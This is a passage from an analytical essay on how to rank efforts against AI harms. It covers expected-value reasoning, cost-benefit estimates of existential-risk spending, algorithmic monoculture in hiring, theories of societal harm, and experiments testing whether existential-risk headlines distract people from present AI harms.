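- It is *reckless*: it would give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
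- It is *timid*: it sometimes refuses a tiny extra risk no matter how much there is to gain.
- It is *non-transitive*: it can hold that one option is better than a second, and the second better than a third, but deny that the first is better than the third.

Maximizing expected value is reckless unless there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. Setting a limit makes it timid, and Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, because each additional year of suffering seems no less bad than the one before. So every way of stopping tiny probabilities from dominating decisions has drawbacks.

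This is also known as Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands your wallet, promising an enormous reward if you hand it over or threatening an enormous disaster if you don't. Such claims are very easy to invent. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers whether a theory deeper than quantum physics might help people make future intelligence friendlier to humans. According to the paper, that depends on whether such a theory exists, whether it would improve computing in principle, whether anyone could exploit the improvement within 30 years, whether physicists will find the theory within 50, and whether the discovery would help. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000. Thousands of similar proposals might have the same chance, and nobody could fund them all.

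Programme B's effect is also 1 in 100,000, but that is the difference made by one modest grant, and the attack itself might be far more likely. Safety work is often like this. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses such chances without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Price replies to the mugging objection that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny. That is true of the 3 per cent and even the 0.38 per cent in the tournament. The objection still works against anyone who says that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction should come before everything else, a claim Kokotajlo calls naive.

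### From a ranking to a portfolio

Whether a serious risk justifies a lot of spending is a question for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jones (2025) attempts one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, giving no weight to future generations. US agencies value an American life at about $10 million, so by their standards avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average yearly income. Jones assumes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for a decade.

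The result depends heavily on the inputs. In Jones's model, the first dollar spent buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. But if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it buys only about 30 cents' worth, so the right amount to spend is zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with the main inputs chosen at random from wide ranges. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations. The figures for how well spending works are guesses, so the model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for setting a budget.

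A sensible funder rarely puts everything into one cause, because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Spending on a cause should stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Effective altruists often estimate the good an extra dollar would do by multiplying three factors. Scale is how much harm a problem causes. Tractability is how much of the problem would go away if people increased their effort by, say, 10 per cent. Neglectedness is how little people spend on it now, which matters because an extra million is a large increase for a small field and a trivial one for a large field.

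Suppose the foundation now has $40 million and can give either programme several grants of $10 million, each less useful than the last.

| Deaths prevented by | First grant | Second grant | Third grant | Fourth grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Programme B (expected) | 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Giving all four grants to B would prevent 170 expected deaths. The best four grants are the first two in each row, which together would prevent 220. If the foundation has again overestimated B tenfold, the best choice is three grants for A and one for B. The mistake therefore misdirects a quarter of the budget, whereas with a single grant it reversed the whole decision. The foundation supports both kinds of work without having to decide which kind it prefers.

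Worldview diversification divides money for a different reason. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable factual and moral beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Someone may care most about the poorest people alive today, animals, or the distant future, and more data might never settle which priority is right. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, decided to put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

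Part of Karnofsky's case is still about expected value. He guesses that in fields such as AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget would achieve 5 units of good under the best and 1 under each of the others. Splitting the budget equally would achieve 14 units, while putting it all into the best would achieve only 10. By the same arithmetic, funding only the best achieves more once it is over nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, as many longtermists believe theirs is.

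His other argument concerns fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did would also support the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose perhaps half of what she could achieve by her own standards, while the others would gain a great deal by theirs. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing the foundation's capital into "buckets" based on such agreements, how plausible each worldview is, and how much is at stake if it is true.

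Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets for each worldview waste money. Suppose that this year the last million in a fund for present harms would prevent one death, while another million for the catastrophe fund would prevent ten, and that next year the figures are reversed. If the first fund lends the second a million now and gets it back next year, each fund prevents nine more deaths. A foundation that forbids the loan does worse by the standards of both worldviews. Sempere would prefer to estimate how much progress in each area is worth relative to the others, though he admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Until they improve, separate funds that can lend to each other seem a reasonable compromise.

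### Ordinary risk management for both

Companies have to plan for common accidents and rare disasters at the same time, usually without splitting into camps. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that people who argue about AI borrow companies' methods. Their example is a chemical manufacturer that faces spills this year and, later, a threat to its whole business because it uses so much carbon. Competent executives would plan for both.

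The main tool is a risk matrix, a chart of likelihood against impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. The response should be proportionate to the risk, and measures against one risk should fit with measures against the others. An organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it (for instance, by buying insurance), or terminate the activity that causes it. A government could therefore take the possibility of extinction seriously and still decide to tolerate the risk for now.

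This would improve much of the public argument, because it makes people say whether they disagree about likelihood, impact or the remedy. But it is too coarse for setting priorities. A box marked "low likelihood" could hold both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance, and the choice between Programmes A and B depended on a much smaller difference. The matrix also ranks risks, whereas a funder has to rank efforts to reduce them. Sætra and Danaher do list "scope for further improvement in control", which is close to tractability, among the things to assess, but the chart leaves it out.

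Society also lacks an equivalent of a company's board, which can decide what counts as a serious loss. Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics regard measuring risks as political because it favours certain perspectives. They doubt that people such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru would fill in a risk matrix with those who fear extinction, but suggest that the two groups might at least cooperate on particular measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

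### Severity and certainty as parts of merit

Severity and certainty are principled grounds for distinguishing between harms, in the sense that they matter to anyone choosing between efforts to prevent them. But an estimate of expected harm already includes both. Suppose Programme B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing 10 million deaths, which amounts to 100 expected deaths prevented. A funder who then gives it extra credit for addressing a catastrophe counts the number of possible victims twice, and one who marks it down for being speculative counts the low probability twice. If the estimate was too confident, the remedy is to correct it. The calculation can also include option value and the special badness of extinction. The exception is a vanishingly small chance of an enormous disaster, where nobody has a satisfactory rule and it is reasonable not to rely on expected value alone.

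Certainty matters for a separate reason when a government wants to use force. The same rough estimate might justify a grant for screening DNA orders but not the prosecution of a company for publishing a model. The company's owners can demand reasons that a grant recipient doesn't need. Their demand would be just as fair if the government proposed to ban their hiring software because an official had guessed that it was biased.

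## Social and legal theory: harms to individuals and harms to society

Anyone who estimates how much harm a project would prevent has to decide what to count. One method is to count individual wrongs, such as each qualified person a hiring tool rejects. People who treat systemic harm as a separate type think this method misses damage that is visible only across many decisions.

### Ten employers and one model

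Suppose an applicant is qualified for a job at each of ten companies, and each company's screening wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. If the companies make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 10 million (0.2¹⁰). If all ten use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is one in five.

On average, she gets two wrong rejections under either arrangement. Ten million applicants like her would get 20 million in total, and an auditor at any one company would find the same 20 per cent error rate. But about one of the 10 million would be wrongly rejected by every company under independent screening, compared with 2 million under the shared model.

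The systemic harm is therefore more than the sum of the individual rejections, because a rejection does far more damage to someone who has already had nine than to someone with nine offers. But it is not more than the sum of what happens to each person, because adding up the results of everyone's whole job search includes the 2 million.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans" that exclude the same people everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the software. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the employers share a ranking. When they do share one, someone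 who just misses out at the first company is next in line at the second. The ten-employer calculation assumes a fixed pass mark, so companies that screen independently accept more people, as though they had more vacancies.

This is right about jobs. It is less damaging if the sum describes only the first stage of hiring, where software decides whose application a person will read. Hedden and Raghavan think that getting through this stage is usually worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job. So a shared model may not leave more people unemployed, but it can still change who is unemployed and for how long. On how long, Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so the same people needn't be rejected every year.

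*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play a set of online games and reuses each person's results for up to 330 days. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently. However, everyone in the simulated sample passed some models, and the least successful person passed 52 of the 495.

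Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as expected by chance. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so ten careful recruiters who shared no software would also reject some of the same people. The pymetrics figures include both shared mistakes and shared correct judgements, and Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict good work.

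Using different models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 firms each rank applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interview the top quarter. Around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with the about 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings were independent.

### When every employer makes a sensible choice

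Employers can lose from monoculture too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own judgement, yet hire worse staff than if neither had adopted it.

An invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, two of them equally good and one poor. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm's own ranking puts the poor candidate first 10 per cent of the time, second 50 per cent and last 40 per cent. The shared algorithm never puts the poor candidate first, and puts them second 44 per cent of the time and last 56 per cent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring a good candidate.

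| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 79.25% | 77.5% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 90.1% | 78% |

Each firm improves its chances by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 78 per cent, when they could have had 79.25. The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If the shared list puts the poor candidate in second place, that firm is certain to hire them, whereas a separate ranking might have placed that candidate lower.

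Examining either firm alone couldn't reveal this loss, because neither has made a mistake. The loss is also small, about one good hire in 80. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared system could combine many algorithms and so keep the benefit of several opinions, though they aren't sure this is practical.

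### The harmless torturers

In hiring, each wrong rejection noticeably hurts someone, but other systemic harms may consist of acts so slight that no single one seems to hurt anyone. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) restates an extreme case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the ordinary version, each of a thousand torturers gives a different victim a thousand tiny electric shocks, which together cause agony. In the other version, each torturer presses a button that gives all thousand victims a single imperceptible shock. When all the torturers press their buttons, every victim suffers the same agony as before, yet each of these "harmless torturers" can truthfully say that no victim would have noticed a difference if he had not pressed his.

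Parfit thought torturers who each add imperceptibly to their victims' pain act just as wrongly as ordinary torturers, and he offered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer causes a large total amount of pain by adding a little to a thousand people's. The other is that each act is wrong because of what the group does together. The explanations lead to different conclusions about a lone torturer who adds one tiny shock to pain with natural causes. In the first printing, Parfit recommended the group explanation as less controversial. In a later one, he asked how it could matter whether someone adds to harm done by other people or by nature, and said he preferred to judge the single act. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but found Parfit's main arguments for this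 "highly questionable".

McMahan thinks both explanations leave something out. He imagines a thousand people who each give one barely perceptible shock to each of a thousand different victims, so that a million people feel a mild annoyance. Each of them causes as much total pain as a harmless torturer does, if one adds up the shocks, but does something much less wrong. He argues that the torturers act worse because each knowingly adds to a very great harm to particular people. He doesn't think it matters whether the torturers are working together.

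If McMahan is right, blame for monoculture depends heavily on what each party knows. A company that buys screening software usually doesn't know how many other employers have rejected the same applicant with it, while the vendor has the client list and the records. Unlike a torturer, neither intends harm, but a vendor that continues after learning that its models repeatedly reject the same qualified people has much less of an excuse than its customers.

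Cases like this also seem to be a problem for the merits-only view. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the problem for consequentialism, the theory that only results make acts right or wrong. If one person's act makes no difference, consequentialism gives no basis for condemning it, even when the result of everyone acting that way is terrible. Efforts to prevent harm have the same problem. Persuading one website in a thousand to stop publishing AI-written fake news may have no noticeable effect on public trust. A ranking by harm prevented would then assign no value to that project or to any of the other 999 like it.

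The philosopher Julia Nefsky describes one response, which is to say that the single act does make a difference, or at least might. Suppose trust collapses once some unknown number of the thousand sites publish fake news, and every number is equally likely. Each site then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that triggers the collapse, so stopping it prevents a thousandth of the damage in expectation. A funder can also treat a campaign aimed at all thousand sites as a single project. The merits-only view can handle such harms, but only if the people doing the ranking remember to include these chances.

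### Harms that give nobody a good lawsuit

Courts can't easily treat many small wrongs as one case. In *Beyond the individual*, a legal study of AI in the European Union, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of a biased facial-recognition system. The system causes individual harm when it leads the police to discriminate against a particular person of colour. It causes collective harm, which is the sum of the individual harms, when it does this to many people of colour. It causes societal harm because everyone, including white people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

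Smuha gives three reasons why individual lawsuits protect this wider interest poorly. People often don't find out that a system has harmed them, or can't prove it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of suing (the threshold problem). And people may agree to a practice because they get something from it, even though others bear the consequences (the egocentrism problem). For example, a voter who shares her data in return for a free app may help a campaign manipulate voters who didn't share theirs.

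The harm may also take years to appear and have many contributors, so that no single supplier, official or company clearly caused it. Smuha finds a model in environmental law, which doesn't wait for somebody with damaged lungs to sue a factory. She proposes published assessments of a system's likely effects before a public authority adopts it, an agency to monitor those effects, and a right for any member of the public to challenge an authority that skips these steps. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, similarly finds that EU rules neglect the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. (EU law does have a category called "systemic risk", but uses the term in a different sense.)

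The comparison with pollution is weak on measurement, because the health of the rule of law is much harder to measure than the oil in a river. Smuha suggests breaking the rule of law into parts, as existing international indexes do. An agency could then publish a score, but it would still have trouble showing that AI had caused a change in that score.

### Accident, misuse and structure

While Smuha sorts harms by who suffers them, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, sort them by how they come about. People usually divide AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

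Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to turn a crisis into a war, although the trains ran as intended. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one country to track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. This could happen even if no AI system failed and nobody misused one.

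The structural perspective is needed when changing one person's behaviour would not make much difference. It is then better to ask what conditions made the harm likely, as one might ask what made a slope steep enough for an avalanche. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply this to the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

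The case shows that a company's incentives can help cause an accident, but it doesn't fit neatly into the structural category, because a single decision to leave the brakes enabled would probably have saved the pedestrian. The incentives explain why other engineers in the same position might also disable the brakes, which matters to regulators trying to prevent future crashes.

Calling a harm structural can also affect who gets the blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* raises the opposite worry, that talk of individual responsibility hides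 systemic failures, much as advice about personal lifestyles has distracted people from the main causes of climate change. Both worries are reasonable, because a company can escape blame by pointing to either market pressure or careless users.

### Systemic does not mean long-term

Societal harms often build up slowly, but the division between individual and societal harms does not match the division between near-term and long-term harms. A robot surgeon that injures a patient in 2050 would do individual harm in the distant future, and the pymetrics applicants who got a negative recommendation everywhere they applied faced a systemic problem several years ago.

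Existential risk doesn't fit the pairing either. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts sudden, decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until another shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, a few technology companies hold enormous wealth, household devices give criminals a way into people's homes, and convincing fakes have made it hard to believe anything. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and governments can't restore order because nobody trusts their announcements. Regional conflicts grow into wars. People now call most of these problems ethical or social risks, which is why Kasirzadeh thinks it unsound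 to study such risks separately from existential risk.

This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread across the world within weeks, but supply chains and economies then largely recovered, and the accumulative story depends on a permanent collapse.

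One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor them. That may be so, but a funder still has to know how much a particular project would lower the chance of collapse. Without some estimate, people could claim that almost any work on AI would prevent an existential catastrophe.

The two types of risk call for different safeguards. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of the most advanced systems. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for problems building up across banks.

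### Why the distinction is useful, and what it can hide

The best reasons for separating individual from systemic harms are practical. An applicant whom ten companies reject receives ten separate rejections, and each company sees only its own error rate. Bommasani and colleagues could detect the pattern of repeated rejection only because a vendor gave them records from many employers. The remedies also differ. An appeal may correct one company's mistake, but not the other nine. Creel's preferred remedy is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening, so that the same people don't always fail. A judge hearing one applicant's case probably couldn't order a whole industry to do that. The applicant might not have a case anyway, since employers are largely free to make bad hiring decisions as long as they don't break discrimination law or some other rule.

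The main argument against distinguishing individual from societal harms is that every systemic harm is ultimately a harm to people. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) divides algorithmic harms into four categories, including loss of liberty, and holds that each has both individual and societal forms. On this view, the two labels describe the same harm, and focusing on its societal form can obscure the victims.

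In the pymetrics records, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants across all positions. American regulators usually look more closely when one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, and here the ratio was nine-tenths. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that about 11 per cent of positions fell short of the four-fifths standard for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If these models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Most applicants didn't report their race, so the true numbers are probably higher. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) likewise finds that when language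 models share biases, some groups face total exclusion more often than others.

It may still be too simple to say that systemic harms are only harms to people. One difficulty is Parfit's non-identity problem, in which a policy can lower the quality of life in future centuries and yet, as Parfit put it in a talk, be "worse for no one". Even then, the harm consists in how badly people live.

Smuha's societal interests are harder to reduce in this way. If a court let AI write its judgments and every judgment happened to be correct, nobody would lose a case they should have won, even if no judge could explain any of the judgments. A supporter of the merits-only view can count the danger that the court will fail to notice its first wrong judgment, which is probably most of what is worrying about the arrangement. The remaining complaint, that people are entitled to judges who understand their own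 decisions, is about legitimacy, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave outside AI safety.

### Whether harm to the worst off counts for more

A harm may matter more when its victims were already badly off. The simplest reason to think so is that the same loss usually does them more damage. A month without wages is an inconvenience to someone with savings, but someone without savings could lose their home. The merits-only view already allows for this if people measure harm by its effect on lives and don't just count rejections or dollars.

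Prioritarianism is the more controversial idea that preventing a loss *of the same size* matters more when the person is worse off. Accepting it can change a decision. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two audits. The first would spare 100 recent graduates a wrongful rejection that would lower each one's well-being by 1 unit. The second would spare 60 people who have been out of work for years a loss of 1.5 units each.

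| What the foundation counts | Graduates | Long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 100 | 60 |
| Loss of well-being | 100 | 90 |
| Loss of well-being, with a weight of 1.25 for the worse off | 100 | 112.5 |

The second audit ranks higher if the weight is above about 1.11. The foundation can apply any weight it chooses within a single ranking, and the weight depends on how badly off the person is, regardless of the type of harm they suffer. A supporter of the merits-only view can therefore accept the weight and rank efforts by weighted harm.

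Giving extra weight to harms to poor people doesn't automatically favour work on bias over work on catastrophe. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would also kill poor people, quite possibly at a higher rate if they had worse hospitals and were less able to stay at home. The extra weight also doesn't apply equally to everyone in a disadvantaged group. A Black executive whom the software rejects may have a strong complaint of discrimination, but that complaint doesn't depend on being poor.

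Contractualism, the moral theory Creel uses against monoculture, is harder to fit into the merits-only view. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues that the people whom a shared algorithm excludes could reasonably reject the arrangement if an alternative that adds little burden would reduce exclusion rather than just shift it to others. Contractualism usually compares one person's complaint with another's and doesn't add complaints together. Someone with ten rejections then has a stronger complaint than anyone with two, however many people have two. The merits-only view can't adopt this method because it ranks efforts by totals.

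Refusing to add up harms across people is hard to defend when the numbers are very unequal. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, argued that many people who each stand to lose less can together have a stronger moral claim than one person who stands to lose more. Most people would probably agree if a million people faced two rejections each and one person faced ten, but they might well disagree if only six people faced two each.

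Hedden and Raghavan also discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something that can't be shared, fairness requires giving each an equal chance of getting it. They answer that job applicants don't have equal claims, since some are better qualified. They also note that if need counts as well as merit, the same people won't always have the strongest claims, because getting a job makes someone's need for the next one less urgent. But employers seldom hire by need, so an ordinary labour market doesn't make this correction. Governments partly make it through unemployment benefits and training. These may help people whom the models keep turning down more than changing the models would, but a funder who compared only AI projects would never discover this.

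## Experiments and surveys: whether worry about one harm crowds out another

A campaign against one AI harm may change how much people do about the others. Suppose a campaign about runaway agents slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe but also makes voters and politicians forget about biased hiring software. The extra discrimination then counts against the campaign, even on the merits-only view. Many critics of the focus on existential risk think it reduces attention to the harms AI causes now, a claim usually called the distraction hypothesis. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the feared result "deferred justice", because fairness would have to wait until somebody had dealt with more speculative dangers.

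### The argument and its three versions

Swoboda and colleagues pieced the argument together from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
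- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both claims. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it probably caused much of the worry as well. Executives had plenty of influence before anyone asked them about extinction, and some of them say the opposite of what the argument predicts. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. Even if all four effects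 were real, more money and interest could help with both present and future harms. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some conflict, since a regulator who cares most about present harms might concentrate on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. That seems fair, but they give only a handful of counterexamples, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. There could also be a distraction that nobody has yet proved.

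"Attention" can refer to at least three things. The first is individual concern. A person who hears about extinction may come to care less about bias. The second is the public agenda, meaning what newspapers cover and what campaigners and parliaments discuss. The third is money and law. One harm can crowd out another in one of these senses but not the others. For example, an editor may drop a story about hiring software to make room for one about extinction, even though reading about extinction would not have made anyone care less about hiring software.

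AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, is mostly concerned with the agenda and funding. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter. They object to the longtermist calculation, in which even a small chance of extinction outweighs anything that happens only in the present. They write that work on present harms and work on future harms could inform each other in theory, but not while "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that the longtermist framework has attracted a great deal of money, and that companies find it convenient because distant risks don't threaten what they sell today.

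Müller and Spielkamp also think these calculations favour disasters with short, simple causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They find this route to collapse about as plausible as one caused by a misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention.

This version of the worry is more careful than most because it includes a reason why one concern would push out the other. Someone who followed the rule they describe would devote almost nothing to reducing present harms. But the reason applies only to people who follow that rule, and a funder can instead worry about extinction for the sake of people alive today, or divide a budget between several causes.

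In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, accuses AI companies of fighting regulation by talking about future catastrophes, which make present harms look small. Tobacco companies fought regulation in the 1950s by asking for more research. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that AI executives had signed, and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules. Some months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

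One event following another is weak evidence that the first caused the second. Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from tobacco. They argue that companies under threat usually play down the dangers of their products, and that warning the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. But safety-washing could still benefit companies if the resulting rules covered only future machines, so the tobacco comparison is largely inconclusive.

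### Whether attention is a fixed pool

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, thinks that complaints about distraction assume too much. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), published as a book chapter in 2026, he asks the reader to imagine two neighbouring fields that share a pool of attention. If the pool is fixed, one field can gain attention only if the other loses it. But interest in one field may convince people that the whole subject matters, and then the pool grows.

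Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI harms, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms, and articles on extinction then rise to 50. If the total stays at 100, articles on present harms fall to 50. If the total rises to 130, they stay at 80, and if it rises to 150, they increase to 100. Attention to present harms therefore grows only if total attention grows by more than attention to extinction does.

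Häggström says that only evidence can show which way the effect goes, and he calls the usual confidence about it premature. The answer probably depends on which resource is being shared. A foundation's budget for this year and the hours in a parliamentary session are fixed, although either may grow later if the subject becomes popular. But a person who starts to fear one thing doesn't have to stop fearing another.

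### Experiments with headlines

The best evidence on individual concern comes from three online experiments in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, so the total was 10,800 people.

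Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about the harms AI does now, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

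The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. These P values include a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
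| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

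People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so the headlines had some effect. If they had also distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of those seven ratings rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and is the only result that could be taken as evidence of distraction. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one per category.

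The samples are large enough that a missed effect is not a serious concern. The third experiment's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales, judging by a calculation from the uncorrected P values.

People in all the groups rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and they thought the immediate harms more likely. They rated ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the most pressing. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more *concerned* about immediate harms. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects that people may only have meant that these harms are more probable, which is unsurprising because some are already happening. The impact ratings support the objection, since people gave existential and immediate harms about the same score.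 It is odd to rate the end of humanity as no more significant than job losses. Participants may not have taken the existential outcomes literally, or a ten-point scale may have been too narrow to show the difference. Either way, these ratings are a poor guide to how people would want to divide a budget.

The answers also formed two clusters, one for existential risks and one for immediate harms. People evidently think of these as different kinds of harm, though this doesn't show whether they should.

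### What the experiments leave open

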